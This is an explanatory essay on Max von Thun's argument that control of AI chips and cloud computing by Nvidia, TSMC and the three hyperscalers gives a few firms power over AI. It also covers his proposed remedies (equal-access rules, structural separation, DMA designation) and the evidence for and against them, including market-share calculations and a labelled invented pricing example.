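# Max von Thun on chips, cloud and computing power as chokepoints in AI

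## Von Thun's argument and the supply chain it concerns

Max von Thun is a competition-policy analyst in Brussels who argues that a few companies can steer the development of artificial intelligence because they control the computing power it runs on. This computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips in data centres. Most AI developers rent it from Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure) or Google (Google Cloud), the three largest cloud providers, known as hyperscalers. All three also build AI models or hold stakes in companies that do, so a developer often depends on a rival for its most expensive input. Von Thun wants governments to require cloud providers to serve all customers on fair and comparable terms, to make Amazon, Google and Microsoft spin off their cloud businesses, and to fund a limited amount of compute for users the market serves badly. Since 2025 he has increasingly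 tied this case to Europe's dependence on the United States, where all three companies are based.

Von Thun directs Open Markets Institute Europe, launched in 2026 by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank. According to his Open Markets Institute staff profile, *Max von Thun*, before joining the institute he advised British parliamentarians on economic policy, advised businesses on EU and UK technology policy, and led research at the Centre for Entrepreneurs. His earlier title, used in texts from 2024 and 2025, was Director of Europe and Transatlantic Partnerships. Most of his longer texts have co-authors, and the institute also publishes positions under its own name. The pieces he signs alone are mostly short newspaper articles.

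Von Thun (2026), in *Welcome to the Nexus*, the opening post of a newsletter on European politics and technology, complains that Europe's leaders for decades put efficiency above sovereignty, resilience and democracy, and accepted concentrated production wherever it promised economies of scale and lower prices. Competition economists commonly ask whether a company's conduct raises prices or worsens products. Von Thun asks that too, but he also objects to the concentrated power itself, so proof that cloud services are cheap and good would not satisfy him.

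### From the chip to the application

The AI supply chain has five stages. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips that AI requires but has no factories, so Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. Cloud providers buy the chips in bulk, install them in data centres and rent out time on them. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that time to train foundation models, the large, general models on which others build, and to run them for customers. The last stage is applications, such as a tool that summarises contracts for lawyers. The tool's maker pays to send a lawyer's document to a foundation model and shows the answer in its own software.

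Von Thun is concerned with chokepoints, the stages that few firms control and that others must pass through. In *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, von Thun and Hanley (2024) put Nvidia's share of advanced chip design and TSMC's share of manufacture at roughly 80 to 95 per cent, and the hyperscalers' share of the cloud market at about two thirds. Many firms sell applications, and new ones appear constantly, but in *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, Hanley and von Thun call this appearance of competition largely an illusion, because the largest technology companies already own or supply the inputs that everyone else needs.

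Nvidia's position rests partly on software. Developers program its chips with CUDA, and moving CUDA code to another company's chips takes time and money, so a competitor with an equally good chip still has to persuade customers to rework their programs. The most serious alternatives in 2024 came from the big technology companies, and von Thun and Hanley thought these would do little to help anyone else. These chips also deepen vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of the supply chain. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains foundation models and sells applications.

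Developers rent computing power because training a large model takes thousands of chips, running for weeks or months in a building with enough electricity and cooling. A young company that bought all this would have to pay up front for hardware that ages quickly, and it might need a very different amount of compute once training ended. Renting spreads the expense over time. It also lets developers avoid the queue for chips, where von Thun and Hanley point out that the largest companies can outbid everyone else. Even renting is so expensive that they thought it nearly impossible for an independent start-up to survive without a sponsor. The sponsor is often also the cloud provider. Von Thun and Hanley cite the $13 billion that Microsoft had by then invested in OpenAI and the $6 billion that Google and Amazon had put into Anthropic.

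Von Thun argues that renting computing power becomes a problem when the supplier also sells models or applications and can favour its own products over those of rivals who depend on it, a practice known as self-preferencing. Renting alone is not the problem, since many businesses rent their premises and buy their electricity without being considered captive to their suppliers.

### Punishing abuses or setting rules in advance

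Governments have two ways of dealing with such a supplier. The first is antitrust law, such as Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty or the Sherman Act in the United States, under which an authority acts after the conduct has taken place. It has to define the market, show that the company dominates it, prove that particular conduct broke the law, and defend its decision in court, which takes years. The authority can judge what the company actually did and leave harmless conduct alone, but a rival may have gone out of business before the ruling, and a fine will not bring it back.

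Von Thun and Hanley regard that record as "too slow and often ineffective", and note that American enforcers chose not to sue the big technology companies in the early 2010s. They saw a chance to act in AI before the same companies had secured their position, which is why they are interested in rules set in advance, known as *ex ante* regulation. The leading example is the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). The European Commission designates a large platform as a "gatekeeper", and a fixed list of duties then applies to it without anyone first having to prove an abuse. Merger control falls between case-by-case enforcement and rules set in advance, because authorities examine deals before they close but do so one at a time. It has also disappointed von Thun's colleagues at the Open Markets Institute, which joined eight partner organisations in urging the Commission to investigate Nvidia's purchase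 of Run:ai, whose software manages the workloads on AI chips. The Commission chose not to intervene.

Rules made in advance have their own weaknesses. Legislators have to guess which conduct will do harm, and they wrote the DMA with app stores and search engines more in mind than data centres. The procedure has not been fast either. Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026) reported in June on the Commission's move to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under the act. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that there was a draft decision by 2 October, with designation due in November. On 6 December Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, wrote that the Commission had still announced nothing, though two unnamed sources had told Reuters that it would. That is more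 than two years after von Thun and Hanley warned of an "ever-narrowing window", and the duties start only some time after designation.

### From AI competition to the cloud, and on to Europe

Von Thun at first treated cloud computing as one of several concerns. In July 2024, according to his Project Syndicate author page, *Max von Thun*, he blamed monopolies for the false statements that AI models produce, because he thought Big Tech was rushing out the technology to entrench its dominance. His report with Daniel Hanley, a legal analyst at the institute, followed in October 2024 with support from the Mozilla Foundation. It covers five resources that large companies hold in abundance: compute, data, capital, technical expertise and "ecosystems" of connected products. Its recommendations are just as broad, and include blocking mergers, cancelling exclusive partnerships between large companies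 and AI start-ups, and making it easier for customers to take their data elsewhere. The report also contains, without much prominence, the two proposals for which von Thun has since become best known. One is a non-discrimination rule for compute, which would require companies to serve all customers on fair and comparable terms. The other is structural separation "where necessary", which would force a company to sell or spin off a business.

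Von Thun's next joint text, *AI and Market Concentration*, written with Courtney Radsch and Michelle Nie, recommended that governments in the United States, the EU and Britain regulate cloud computing as a public utility. It also called for merger control, antitrust cases, and the enforcement of privacy and copyright law. Radsch directs the institute's Center for Journalism and Liberty, and Nie was then the institute's fellow for EU technology policy. In his own statement on the brief, von Thun rejected a "wait and see" approach and told governments to use the powers they already had.

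Von Thun turned entirely to the cloud in *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, a report he wrote with Claire Lavin, published by the Open Markets Institute on 13 May 2025. The report treats AI as one of many things that depend on the cloud, along with hospitals, banks and armed forces. Its models for regulation are electricity, telecommunications and railways. It calls for a dedicated regulator, for the hyperscalers' parent companies to divest their cloud businesses, and for some public compute, meaning computing power that the state funds or runs for public bodies, researchers, non-profits or small firms. It does not propose that the state replace private providers.

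Thirteen days later, von Thun made the case under his own name in *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three*, which the Financial Times published on 26 May 2025. The article compares the cloud to a public utility and calls for non-discriminatory access, modelled on telecoms rules. It is more tentative about separation than the institute's summary of the report. The summary says the parent companies "would be required to divest", whereas the article says governments "should consider" separation, which von Thun calls the most ambitious of his proposals. The softer wording may only reflect a shorter article for a general readership, but it is not a demand for immediate break-up.

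Von Thun then turned to Europe. The institute had already told the Commission that its planned Cloud and AI Development Act would fall short unless it confronted the dominance of the three American providers. In the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act*, von Thun says Europe would never hand its power grid to "three foreign corporations" and asks why it should accept such an arrangement for its digital infrastructure. By February 2026 he had put the programme in terms of European law. In *Taming the Hyperscalers*, he and Colville want the Commission to speed up the designation of AWS and Azure under the DMA, open a separate investigation of Google Cloud, and make full use of the Data Act, an EU law that, among other things, makes it easier to switch cloud providers. They would amend the DMA so that its duties fully cover the cloud,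 and add a formal obligation to offer access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. They also mention functional separation as a milder alternative to a sale, under which Amazon would keep AWS but have to run it independently.

Von Thun's remedies have changed much less than his reasons for them. Equal access and separation appear in both 2024 and 2026. He first defended them as a way to protect competition in AI, then added the safety of an essential service, and now relies heavily on concerns about who can put pressure on Europe. This last argument has brought him a larger audience in Brussels, where digital sovereignty is now a common phrase, but it needs different evidence from an argument about market power.

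### Outages, espionage and the reach of US law

In the Financial Times article, von Thun warns that centralised infrastructure is vulnerable to "espionage, sabotage, human error and natural disasters". The institute's favourite example is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, and its announcement of a webinar on *Engineering the Cloud Commons* put the economic damage at more than $5 billion. The example supports this warning less than it seems to, because CrowdStrike is a security company and its faulty update crashed Windows computers whether or not they had anything to do with a hyperscaler's data centres. The failure shows the risk of very many organisations relying on the same software.

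The AWS failure of October 2025 fits the argument better. *Amazon outage shows EU heads are still in the cloud* (Beattie, 2025) recounts that it lasted several hours and apparently took down the language app Duolingo and the games platform Roblox. Engineers fixed it quite quickly and stock markets did not react. Beattie still thought it showed that cloud companies had become chokepoints for global commerce, and worried more about deliberate manipulation than about accidents. Whether a market with more providers would be safer is a harder question than von Thun's articles suggest. Each failure would affect fewer customers, but small providers may fail more often and have less to spend on security. The audits and stress tests he proposes would help in either kind of market. Spinning AWS off from Amazon would not help, at least in the short run, because the new company would run the same data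 centres for the same customers.

Von Thun also writes that the US Cloud Act and other statutes require American providers to hand over data to their government "when asked, even if stored on foreign soil". He is right that the requirement covers data stored abroad, so using a data centre in Frankfurt does not remove the problem. But "when asked" goes too far, at least for the Cloud Act, under which the authorities need a warrant or another legal order, depending on the kind of data. European governments may still reasonably dislike that an American court could decide the matter.

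Researchers disagree about the remedy. American providers now sell "sovereign" clouds to European customers, but Clingendael's *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) finds that these do not resolve the core concerns about confidentiality and continuity of service. *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that sovereign clouds in general give governments more control but no more technical security, while raising costs and reducing innovation. Both can be right, because a service can be very hard to hack while its provider still has to obey an order from Washington. How much a country should spend on protection against such an order depends on how likely it thinks one is.

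Von Thun thinks a US cut-off of technology has become likely enough to plan for. His 2026 Guardian article, *Europe is starting to break up with US big tech*, opens with Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge at the International Criminal Court who lost her credit cards and her accounts with American companies overnight after the Trump administration sanctioned her. He then cites a US government order that Anthropic limit foreign nationals' access to its products on security grounds, and asks what would happen if Washington cut off advanced chips during a trade dispute. The chip cut-off is hypothetical, but the other two cases happened, and they show that the American state can use private companies to exclude people abroad.

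They do less to support a break-up. Sanctions bind American companies of every size, and an independent AWS would still be an American company under the Cloud Act. A European supplier would have helped Judge Hohler, which makes von Thun's competition argument relevant again. In *Testimony before the European Parliament's Internal Market Committee*, he attributes the weakness of European cloud providers, whose share of their home market has halved since 2017, to structural barriers and unfair practices by the hyperscalers. If he is right, sovereignty requires opening the market first. If European providers lag mainly for other reasons, fair access rules will leave the dependence roughly unchanged.

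Von Thun's latest writing, a newsletter post from August 2026, gives some support to the second possibility. He lists restrictions on American AI models and Chinese export controls on rare earths as signs that Europe is at the mercy of others, and names concentrated power as the root cause of many of Europe's troubles. But he also cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that barriers inside the European market amount to a tariff of 44 per cent on goods and 110 per cent on services, and says this fragmentation undermines efforts to build local alternatives. Amazon did not create these barriers, which make it harder for a European cloud company to sell across the continent.

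## How control of chips and cloud becomes power over AI

Von Thun's remedies make sense only if the companies that supply compute can use it to influence which AI developers succeed. Von Thun and Hanley described how they could do this through the shortage of advanced chips, the cloud providers' position as both suppliers and rivals, and deals that give start-ups compute in return for a share of the business. Their report mixes conduct that had already happened by 2024 with conduct they predicted from how the same companies had behaved in search, app stores and online retail. They acknowledge this, but the two kinds of example still need to be separated because the argument for acting early relies heavily on the predictions.

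### Scarce chips and Nvidia's software

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, demand for AI chips far exceeded what factories could produce. The shortage raised prices, which favoured the richest buyers. Where orders still exceeded supply, Nvidia had to choose which customers to serve first, and it did not have to explain its choice. Many of the chips went into the hyperscalers' data centres, so a start-up could end up renting chips from the company that had outbid it for them.

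CUDA keeps developers with Nvidia even when chips are plentiful, because each new program they write with it adds to the work of switching. Engineers also learn CUDA because employers use it, which makes it harder for other employers to choose anything else.

The shortage and high prices were real, though von Thun and Hanley noted that both had started to ease. They inferred Nvidia's power to pick its customers from its dominance of chip design. Their account of the chip market gives no example of a developer that Nvidia refused or punished.

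Their doubts about the big technology companies' own chips are now partly out of date. Saari and Wu (2026), in *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe*, a study for the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, report that Google trained its Gemini 3 model on its own chips, called TPUs, and supplies them to outside customers. Some leading AI labs use Amazon's chips, and AMD, another American chip designer, is catching up with Nvidia. Developers can therefore avoid relying on Nvidia, but those who rent TPUs from Google become more dependent on a company that also sells AI models. Google has also promised to pay for capacity at Fluidstack, a smaller cloud provider, and Saari and Wu believe it did so to persuade Fluidstack to use TPUs. If such deals become common, developers could use Google's chips without being customers of Google's cloud.

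### Cloud providers that compete with their customers

Suppose a start-up trains a foundation model on AWS and sells access to it through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models hosted on its servers. Amazon also offers its own models there, along with those of Anthropic, in which it has invested. Amazon could list these models ahead of the start-up's, or bundle them with cloud services customers already buy. It could give Anthropic the newest chips first. In the worst case, it could slow or cut off the start-up's computing.

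Amazon also has good reasons not to do any of this. It earns money whenever the start-up rents a server, and a cloud provider with a reputation for sabotage would lose other customers too. Mistreating the start-up is profitable only if Amazon gains more from selling models than it loses in cloud business. The loss is small if the start-up cannot easily leave, which is why lock-in matters so much to von Thun's argument.

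The evidence for lock-in is good. By the end of 2023, regulators in Britain, France and the Netherlands had studied the cloud market. Von Thun and Hanley cite the regulators' findings on egress fees, selective discounts and credits, restrictive contracts, and technical obstacles to using several providers together. These practices affect cloud customers in general, but they are not evidence of a provider attacking a competitor in AI.

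There is less proof of favouritism. Von Thun and Hanley write that cloud providers "can and already do" give their own AI products and partners better access to compute. Their example is a reported plan by Microsoft and OpenAI for a $100 billion supercomputer, which would "presumably" not be open to others on equal terms. Perhaps so, but a supplier that reserves capacity for a huge customer may just be filling a large order. They also say that Amazon has copied its cloud customers' applications, and their source is an earlier article by Hanley.

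Von Thun and Hanley's closest example of a threat to cut off a rival comes from search. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Microsoft had threatened to withdraw its search index from other search engines if they used it to build AI tools. They concede that it "remains to be seen" whether cloud providers will commonly degrade or shut off access to compute. A start-up might not be able to tell if this happened, since it cannot see how its provider allocates chips among customers. That is a reasonable argument for inspection powers, but it is not evidence that the abuse is happening.

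### Compute in exchange for equity and access

In a typical partnership, a cloud provider invests in a start-up, which spends much of the money on the provider's cloud. The provider gets a stake, a large customer and often early or fuller access to the start-up's technology, which it can offer to its customers. Because neither company formally buys the other, the deal may escape merger control.

Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI was the tightest of these in 2024. OpenAI had to use Azure, and Microsoft reportedly held a stake of nearly half and a right to 75 per cent of OpenAI's profits. Anthropic had more freedom. It gave Amazon's engineers and AWS customers privileged access to its models, but the deal did not appear to tie it to Amazon's cloud, and Google was also an investor. Microsoft hired the chief executive and much of the staff of Inflection, another AI start-up, and so obtained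 most of what was valuable in the company without acquiring it.

An exclusive deal stops other cloud providers from competing for the start-up's business. Von Thun and Hanley argue that the partners also stop competing with each other, since OpenAI would not want to anger its main source of money and compute, and Microsoft would not want to undermine its own investment. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. They point out that Microsoft retired its voice assistant Cortana after launching Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models. Companies often retire an old product when they have a better one, regardless of who made the new one.

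The terms have since loosened. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute and held a stake of about 27 per cent in the company. A month later Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of compute from Azure, while Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. OpenAI has also turned to smaller suppliers. According to Saari and Wu, a Norwegian joint venture involving the British cloud company Nscale aims to deliver 100,000 Nvidia chips for OpenAI's use by the end of 2026. The fear that each leading developer would belong to a single cloud now looks exaggerated, but investment is still being exchanged for cloud purchases, in much larger amounts than before.

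Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026 also weakens the claim that an AI start-up can hardly survive without a sponsor. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put the base offering at about $81 billion. A company that can raise so much from the stock market does not have to accept whatever terms Amazon or Google offers. But Saari and Wu cite an estimate that one gigawatt of AI compute costs $50 billion, so $81 billion would buy only about 1.6 gigawatts, less than the 2.2 gigawatts AWS is planning for a single project in Indiana. Anthropic can now choose more freely among suppliers, but it would struggle to do without them. Few other start-ups could raise nearly as much.

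### What market shares leave out

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add the squares, so that large companies count for more. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of ten equal-sized companies scores 1,000.

Von Thun and Hanley gave the hyperscalers about two thirds of the cloud market in 2024. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), Amazon had 29 per cent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. Their contribution to the index was:

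29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410

Alibaba, the next largest provider, had 4 per cent, so the remaining 38 per cent of the market could add at most about 150 points. The total is therefore well below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US government's 2023 Merger Guidelines. Global Legal Post reports that the Trump administration's antitrust agencies decided to keep those guidelines.

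A year later the figure was lower still. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives Synergy's latest shares as 26 per cent for Amazon, 19 for Microsoft and 16 for Google, which together contribute 1,293 points. Advanced chip design is much more concentrated. Even if Nvidia had only 80 per cent of it, the bottom of von Thun and Hanley's range for 2024, it would contribute 6,400 points by itself.

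Von Thun's case against the cloud providers can hold even with a modest index score, because the index doesn't measure how hard it is to leave a supplier or what else the supplier sells. If Google sold all its AI models, its cloud share and the index would stay the same, but the conflict of interest would be gone. A start-up whose data, software and staff training are tied to Azure cannot quickly switch to AWS, even though AWS is larger.

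The shares also make cloud providers look more independent of one another than they are. Synergy counts Anthropic as a separate provider with 2 per cent of the market, though Amazon and Google have invested in it. The figures cover all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary storage and web hosting, and Saari and Wu found no systematic data on who controls the part used for AI. Von Thun's argument would be only slightly weaker without the two-thirds figure.

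### Smaller clouds and their dependence on Nvidia

The most obvious alternative to a hyperscaler is a cloud provider that has no AI models to promote. Saari and Wu studied 19 alternatives operating in Europe. Six were conventional cloud companies and 13 were "neoclouds", which specialise in compute for AI. Neoclouds can be much cheaper. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, found that a server with Nvidia's H100 chips cost on average $98 an hour from a hyperscaler and $34 from a neocloud.

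About 78 per cent of the 19 providers had strategic partnerships with Nvidia, which gave them preferential access to chips and in some cases investment. Saari and Wu chose well-known and politically prominent companies, so the percentage may not hold for smaller ones. Nvidia helps these providers because it wants customers other than the hyperscalers, which are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. It has financed CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, which buys Nvidia chips and uses them as collateral for loans to buy more.

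The arrangement is risky for the borrower. Nvidia tries to launch a new product every 12 to 18 months, and each launch lowers the value of the chips a neocloud is still paying for. Nvidia also runs a marketplace, DGX Cloud Lepton, that pools capacity from many providers. The marketplace brings providers customers, but it also makes them easy to replace, which lowers their margins.

Hyperscalers are among the neoclouds' biggest customers, so many of the largest neoclouds in effect provide overflow capacity for the companies they are supposed to challenge. Saari and Wu cite an estimate that Microsoft's contracts and compute for OpenAI account for 62 to 77 per cent of CoreWeave's $5.25 billion revenue. CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, Nebius and Lambda, would together have only about $1 billion in revenue without business from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia.

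Neoclouds get worse terms from their suppliers than hyperscalers do. In the EU, hyperscalers pay about 25 per cent less for space in other companies' data centres than wholesale customers do, and about half the retail price. A start-up may still be better off renting from a neocloud, which usually has no competing model to favour. But if Microsoft cut its orders, some neoclouds might not survive long.

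### The case that the market is still open

Some of the same evidence suggests the market remains contestable, meaning that new companies can enter easily enough to limit how badly established ones treat their customers. Amazon lost three percentage points of the cloud market in a year. Haranas reports that the market grew by 55 per cent over that period, to $168 billion a quarter, and that SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, entered Synergy Research Group's top ten with 3 per cent of the market. According to Synergy's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, CoreWeave went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly cloud revenue within two years.

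Google, however, gained most of the share that Amazon lost. Its share rose by three points, and the three hyperscalers together still had 61 per cent, the same as in 2023. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many newcomers would find profitability "a huge challenge" and that he expected consolidation. The successful entrants also tend to have billions of dollars behind them. Their arrival may help a large AI developer bargain for lower prices, but it does not mean that a small company could build its own cloud.

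The hyperscalers' spending supports both sides. In its October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, Fortune put planned capital expenditure for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet and about $170 billion for Microsoft. A secure monopolist would have little reason to expand this fast, since it could restrict supply and charge more. But spending on this scale also keeps others out, because hyperscalers can pay for much of it from existing profits, while neoclouds mostly borrow. Saari and Wu warn that if demand for AI weakened, the hyperscalers could absorb the losses and buy up their struggling competitors.

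Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better argument for optimism. A company that uses one does not have to pay to train a foundation model or accept OpenAI's or Anthropic's conditions. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Some open-weight models do come with conditions. Von Thun and Hanley complained that Meta's licence barred developers from using its model to train competing language models and required very large businesses to obtain a separate licence. Even a model without conditions needs chips to run on, so it weakens the power of model developers more than that of compute suppliers.

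Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, reaches a similar view by a different route. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, thinks the structure of the AI market is not settled and will depend on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. This gives him four scenarios:

- **Generic AI:** Models are interchangeable and cheap to build. Most of the value goes to applications and distribution.
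- **Brent Crude AI:** Models are interchangeable, like barrels of oil, but only very large companies can afford to produce them.
- **Specialized Frontiers:** General-purpose models are largely interchangeable, but companies with proprietary data and close ties to particular industries keep an advantage in their fields.
- **Big AI:** Each new generation needs more compute, data and capital than the last, and models remain distinct. The largest technology companies dominate.

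Of the four scenarios, von Thun's warnings best fit Big AI, the only one that Gahntz thinks would justify the very high valuations of the leading AI labs. But Gahntz expects compute and chip providers to do well in all four, which supports von Thun's decision to concentrate on the cloud after starting with AI as a whole.

In Generic AI, however, Amazon could make a great deal of money from running cheap models without controlling the market or having much say over which models succeed, provided that developers could move their work to another cloud. Their ability to move depends less on the models than on the contracts, fees and technical barriers that keep customers from switching.

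## Rules requiring cloud providers to treat customers equally

Von Thun wants to remove those barriers and to make providers treat the customers who stay equally. His 2024 report with Hanley described this duty only in general terms, and most of the details come from his institute, the Open Markets Institute. In its *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a 2025 submission to the European Commission with no named author, the institute asks that providers publish the price and terms of each service, show that their prices are in proportion to their costs, and offer all customers the same rates. Providers could not arbitrarily restrict, degrade or cut off a customer's access, or give privileged access to selected customers or to their own products. The institute also wants to ban unfair contract and licensing terms.

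The institute also wants to abolish egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds, because equal treatment matters less to customers who can easily leave. It would also require data portability, so that customers can take their data away in a form another provider can use, and interoperability, so that services from different providers work together. A company could then store its records in one cloud and analyse them in another. The institute would first apply this interoperability requirement to basic computing and storage, and later extend it so that software developers could offer a product on several clouds at once.

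The cost test goes further than equal treatment, because the institute would object even to a provider that overcharged every customer by the same amount. The institute cites margins of 20 to 40 per cent, from a 2023 study by the British communications regulator Ofcom, as proof of monopoly profits. The test would be hard to apply to AI chips because nobody knows in advance how long this year's chips will be worth renting. The owner of a $30,000 chip has to recover $10,000 a year if the chip lasts three years but only $5,000 a year if it lasts six.

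### An invented example

The following case and all its figures are invented. A start-up rents 1,000 chips for 90 days, or 2,160 hours, to train a foundation model. Its cloud provider sells a competing model and also owns part of another developer, its partner, which rents the same number of chips for the same period. The start-up pays $4 per chip per hour and the partner pays $2.50:

Start-up: 1,000 × 2,160 × $4.00 = $8.64 million

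Partner: 1,000 × 2,160 × $2.50 = $5.40 million

The partner saves $3.24 million. It also gets the provider's newest chips six months before the start-up can order them.

Some of the discount may be legitimate. Suppose the partner has paid in advance and committed to renting for three years, which saves the provider $0.70 per chip-hour because its machines are less likely to sit idle. Under the institute's rule, the provider could publish a price of $3.30 for anyone who makes the same commitment. The start-up could accept it or keep paying $4 and remain free to leave. But the provider could not give the partner the remaining $0.80 of the discount, worth about $1.7 million over the 90 days, just because it owns a stake in the partner.

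The rule would also forbid reserving the newest chips for the partner. But the provider would still have to ration them if there were too few for everyone. An auction would treat all bidders alike but give the chips to the richest, which is what von Thun objects to. Sharing them in proportion to orders would encourage customers to order more than they need. The institute's proposals don't specify a method, so a regulator would have to choose one.

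Portability would be of limited help to the start-up. If it had two million gigabytes of training data and the egress fee were five cents per gigabyte, moving the data out would cost $100,000, little more than 1 per cent of its bill for chips. Rewriting software built around the provider's own tools would be a greater expense. Common standards would reduce that work, but they would not make CUDA code run on Google's TPUs. Egress fees would matter more if the start-up wanted to train its model in one cloud and serve customers from another, because it might have to move data repeatedly.

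Some favours would be very hard to detect. The provider could replace the start-up's broken chips more slowly, or spread the start-up's chips around the data centre so that they exchange data more slowly. It could give the partner's engineers advance notice of new hardware. It could also charge the partner the full $4 and return the $3.24 million by investing on generous terms, so that the invoices looked identical. Favouritism towards the provider's own model team is even harder to police, because any payment for chips only moves money between two accounts of the same company. The institute wants providers to report how many chips they have and how much capacity customers use or reserve. These reports would help with planning, but an inspector looking for favouritism would also need allocation records and investment contracts.

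### Discounts for large customers

Whether a volume discount counts as discrimination depends on who can get it and why the provider offers it. The institute would ban discounts and credits "tailored to individual customers", which seems to allow a published discount open to anyone. That leaves a loophole, because a provider could offer 40 per cent off to any customer that rents 500,000 chips for five years, knowing that only one or two developers could do so. The cost test would close most of the loophole, since the provider would have to show that such an order was that much cheaper to serve. EU competition law similarly forbids dominant companies to apply different conditions to equivalent transactions, and a small order that the customer can cancel is not equivalent to a large prepaid one.

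Many large cloud customers promise to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for lower prices. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined these agreements in a cloud investigation that ended in July 2025. Its inquiry group did not find that they harmed competition, though it agreed with much of von Thun's account of lock-in.

Banning private deals could also raise prices. In a market with three large sellers, a seller can use a secret discount to win a customer without its rivals immediately matching the offer. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete makers actually charged, and within a year those prices had risen by 15 to 20 per cent. Cloud services are more varied than concrete, which makes it harder for sellers to coordinate. Still, the institute would do better to recommend that providers show individual contracts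 to a regulator rather than to the whole market.

### The legal routes and their weaknesses

Existing antitrust law could already impose equal access on a provider that had abused its dominance, though slowly. Von Thun and Hanley note that the Commission took seven years to decide that Google had favoured its own shopping service, and that the appeals ended only in September 2024. A remedy also has to address the conduct the authority has proved, so it may leave other barriers in place. Someone then has to check that the company complies. They point out that the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013 for failing to offer Windows users a choice of browsers as it had promised. Compliance with their own non-discrimination rule would be harder to check, because hardly anyone outside a cloud company can see how it allocates chips, whereas anyone with a Windows computer could see whether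 the choice of browsers was there.

In a market investigation, an authority studies a whole market and can impose remedies on every company in it without proving that any of them broke the law. Von Thun and Hanley like this tool, but few authorities have it. The Commission considered acquiring this power but dropped the idea. Its existing sector inquiries let it collect information but not impose remedies.

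Common carriage is the old duty in American law of railways, telegraphs and telephone companies to serve all customers on equal terms. Von Thun and Hanley argue that applying it to cloud providers would in effect cancel deals that give a partner exclusive or preferential access to compute. Providers could still refuse some customers, just as railways could turn away drunks and people without tickets. But when they wrote, nobody had successfully applied the doctrine to a company like Google or Microsoft. Ohio's attorney general was suing to have Google declared a common carrier, with a supporting brief from the Open Markets Institute. Congress could settle the question by passing a law, but von Thun and Hanley expected that to be difficult.

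Utility regulation is the European equivalent and the model for much of von Thun's later work. When European governments opened telecoms and energy to competition, they made the former monopolies give rivals access to their networks on fair and transparent terms. A similar law for the cloud would last longer than a remedy in a single case and have more democratic legitimacy, but it would take years to pass. Analysys Mason's *The European telecoms regulatory framework* (2024), which the consultancy wrote for AWS, rejects telecoms rules as unsuited to the cloud. This is partly right, because the former telephone monopolies owned wires to nearly every home that nobody could afford to duplicate, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Google have each built their own data centres. Von Thun's comparison works better for a customer already tied to one of these companies than for one still choosing a provider.

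He and Colville propose pairing the FRAND duty with a central EU body to oversee the dominant providers. The DMA already contains a FRAND duty, but it covers app stores, search engines and social networks. Extending that duty to the cloud would be quicker than writing a utility law, but it would not settle what a fair price is. Companies that license patents on FRAND terms have spent years in court over that.

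The DMA is already in force and covers cloud computing, but Von Thun and Hanley found large gaps in it. Foundation models are not on its list of services, and the article on switching covers only applications that people reach through the gatekeeper's own service. The Open Markets Institute concludes in *Open Markets Submits Review of the Digital Markets Act* that only some duties could apply to the cloud immediately, including data portability and the ban on using business customers' data to develop competing services, and that the Commission would have to amend the duties on interoperability, fair access, tying and self-preferencing. On that reading, designating the hypothetical provider as a gatekeeper would stop it from using the start-up's data to improve its own model, but would probably not change the partner's $2.50 price.

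### What the British and European authorities decided

The CMA's investigation tested von Thun's argument and the tool he favoured. Ofcom referred the cloud market to the CMA in October 2023. The inquiry group's final decision, on 31 July 2025, found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that egress fees and technical barriers discouraged customers from switching or using several clouds. It also found that Microsoft charged more for using some of its software on rival clouds. This is good evidence of a company using one product to favour another, although the rivals harmed included Amazon and Google.

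But after a 21-month investigation, the group recommended that the CMA consider investigating AWS and Microsoft under a newer law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, instead of imposing remedies itself. That law lets the CMA write rules for a particular company once it has found that the company has "strategic market status", a process that can take nine months. Von Thun and Hanley had praised this flexibility in 2024.

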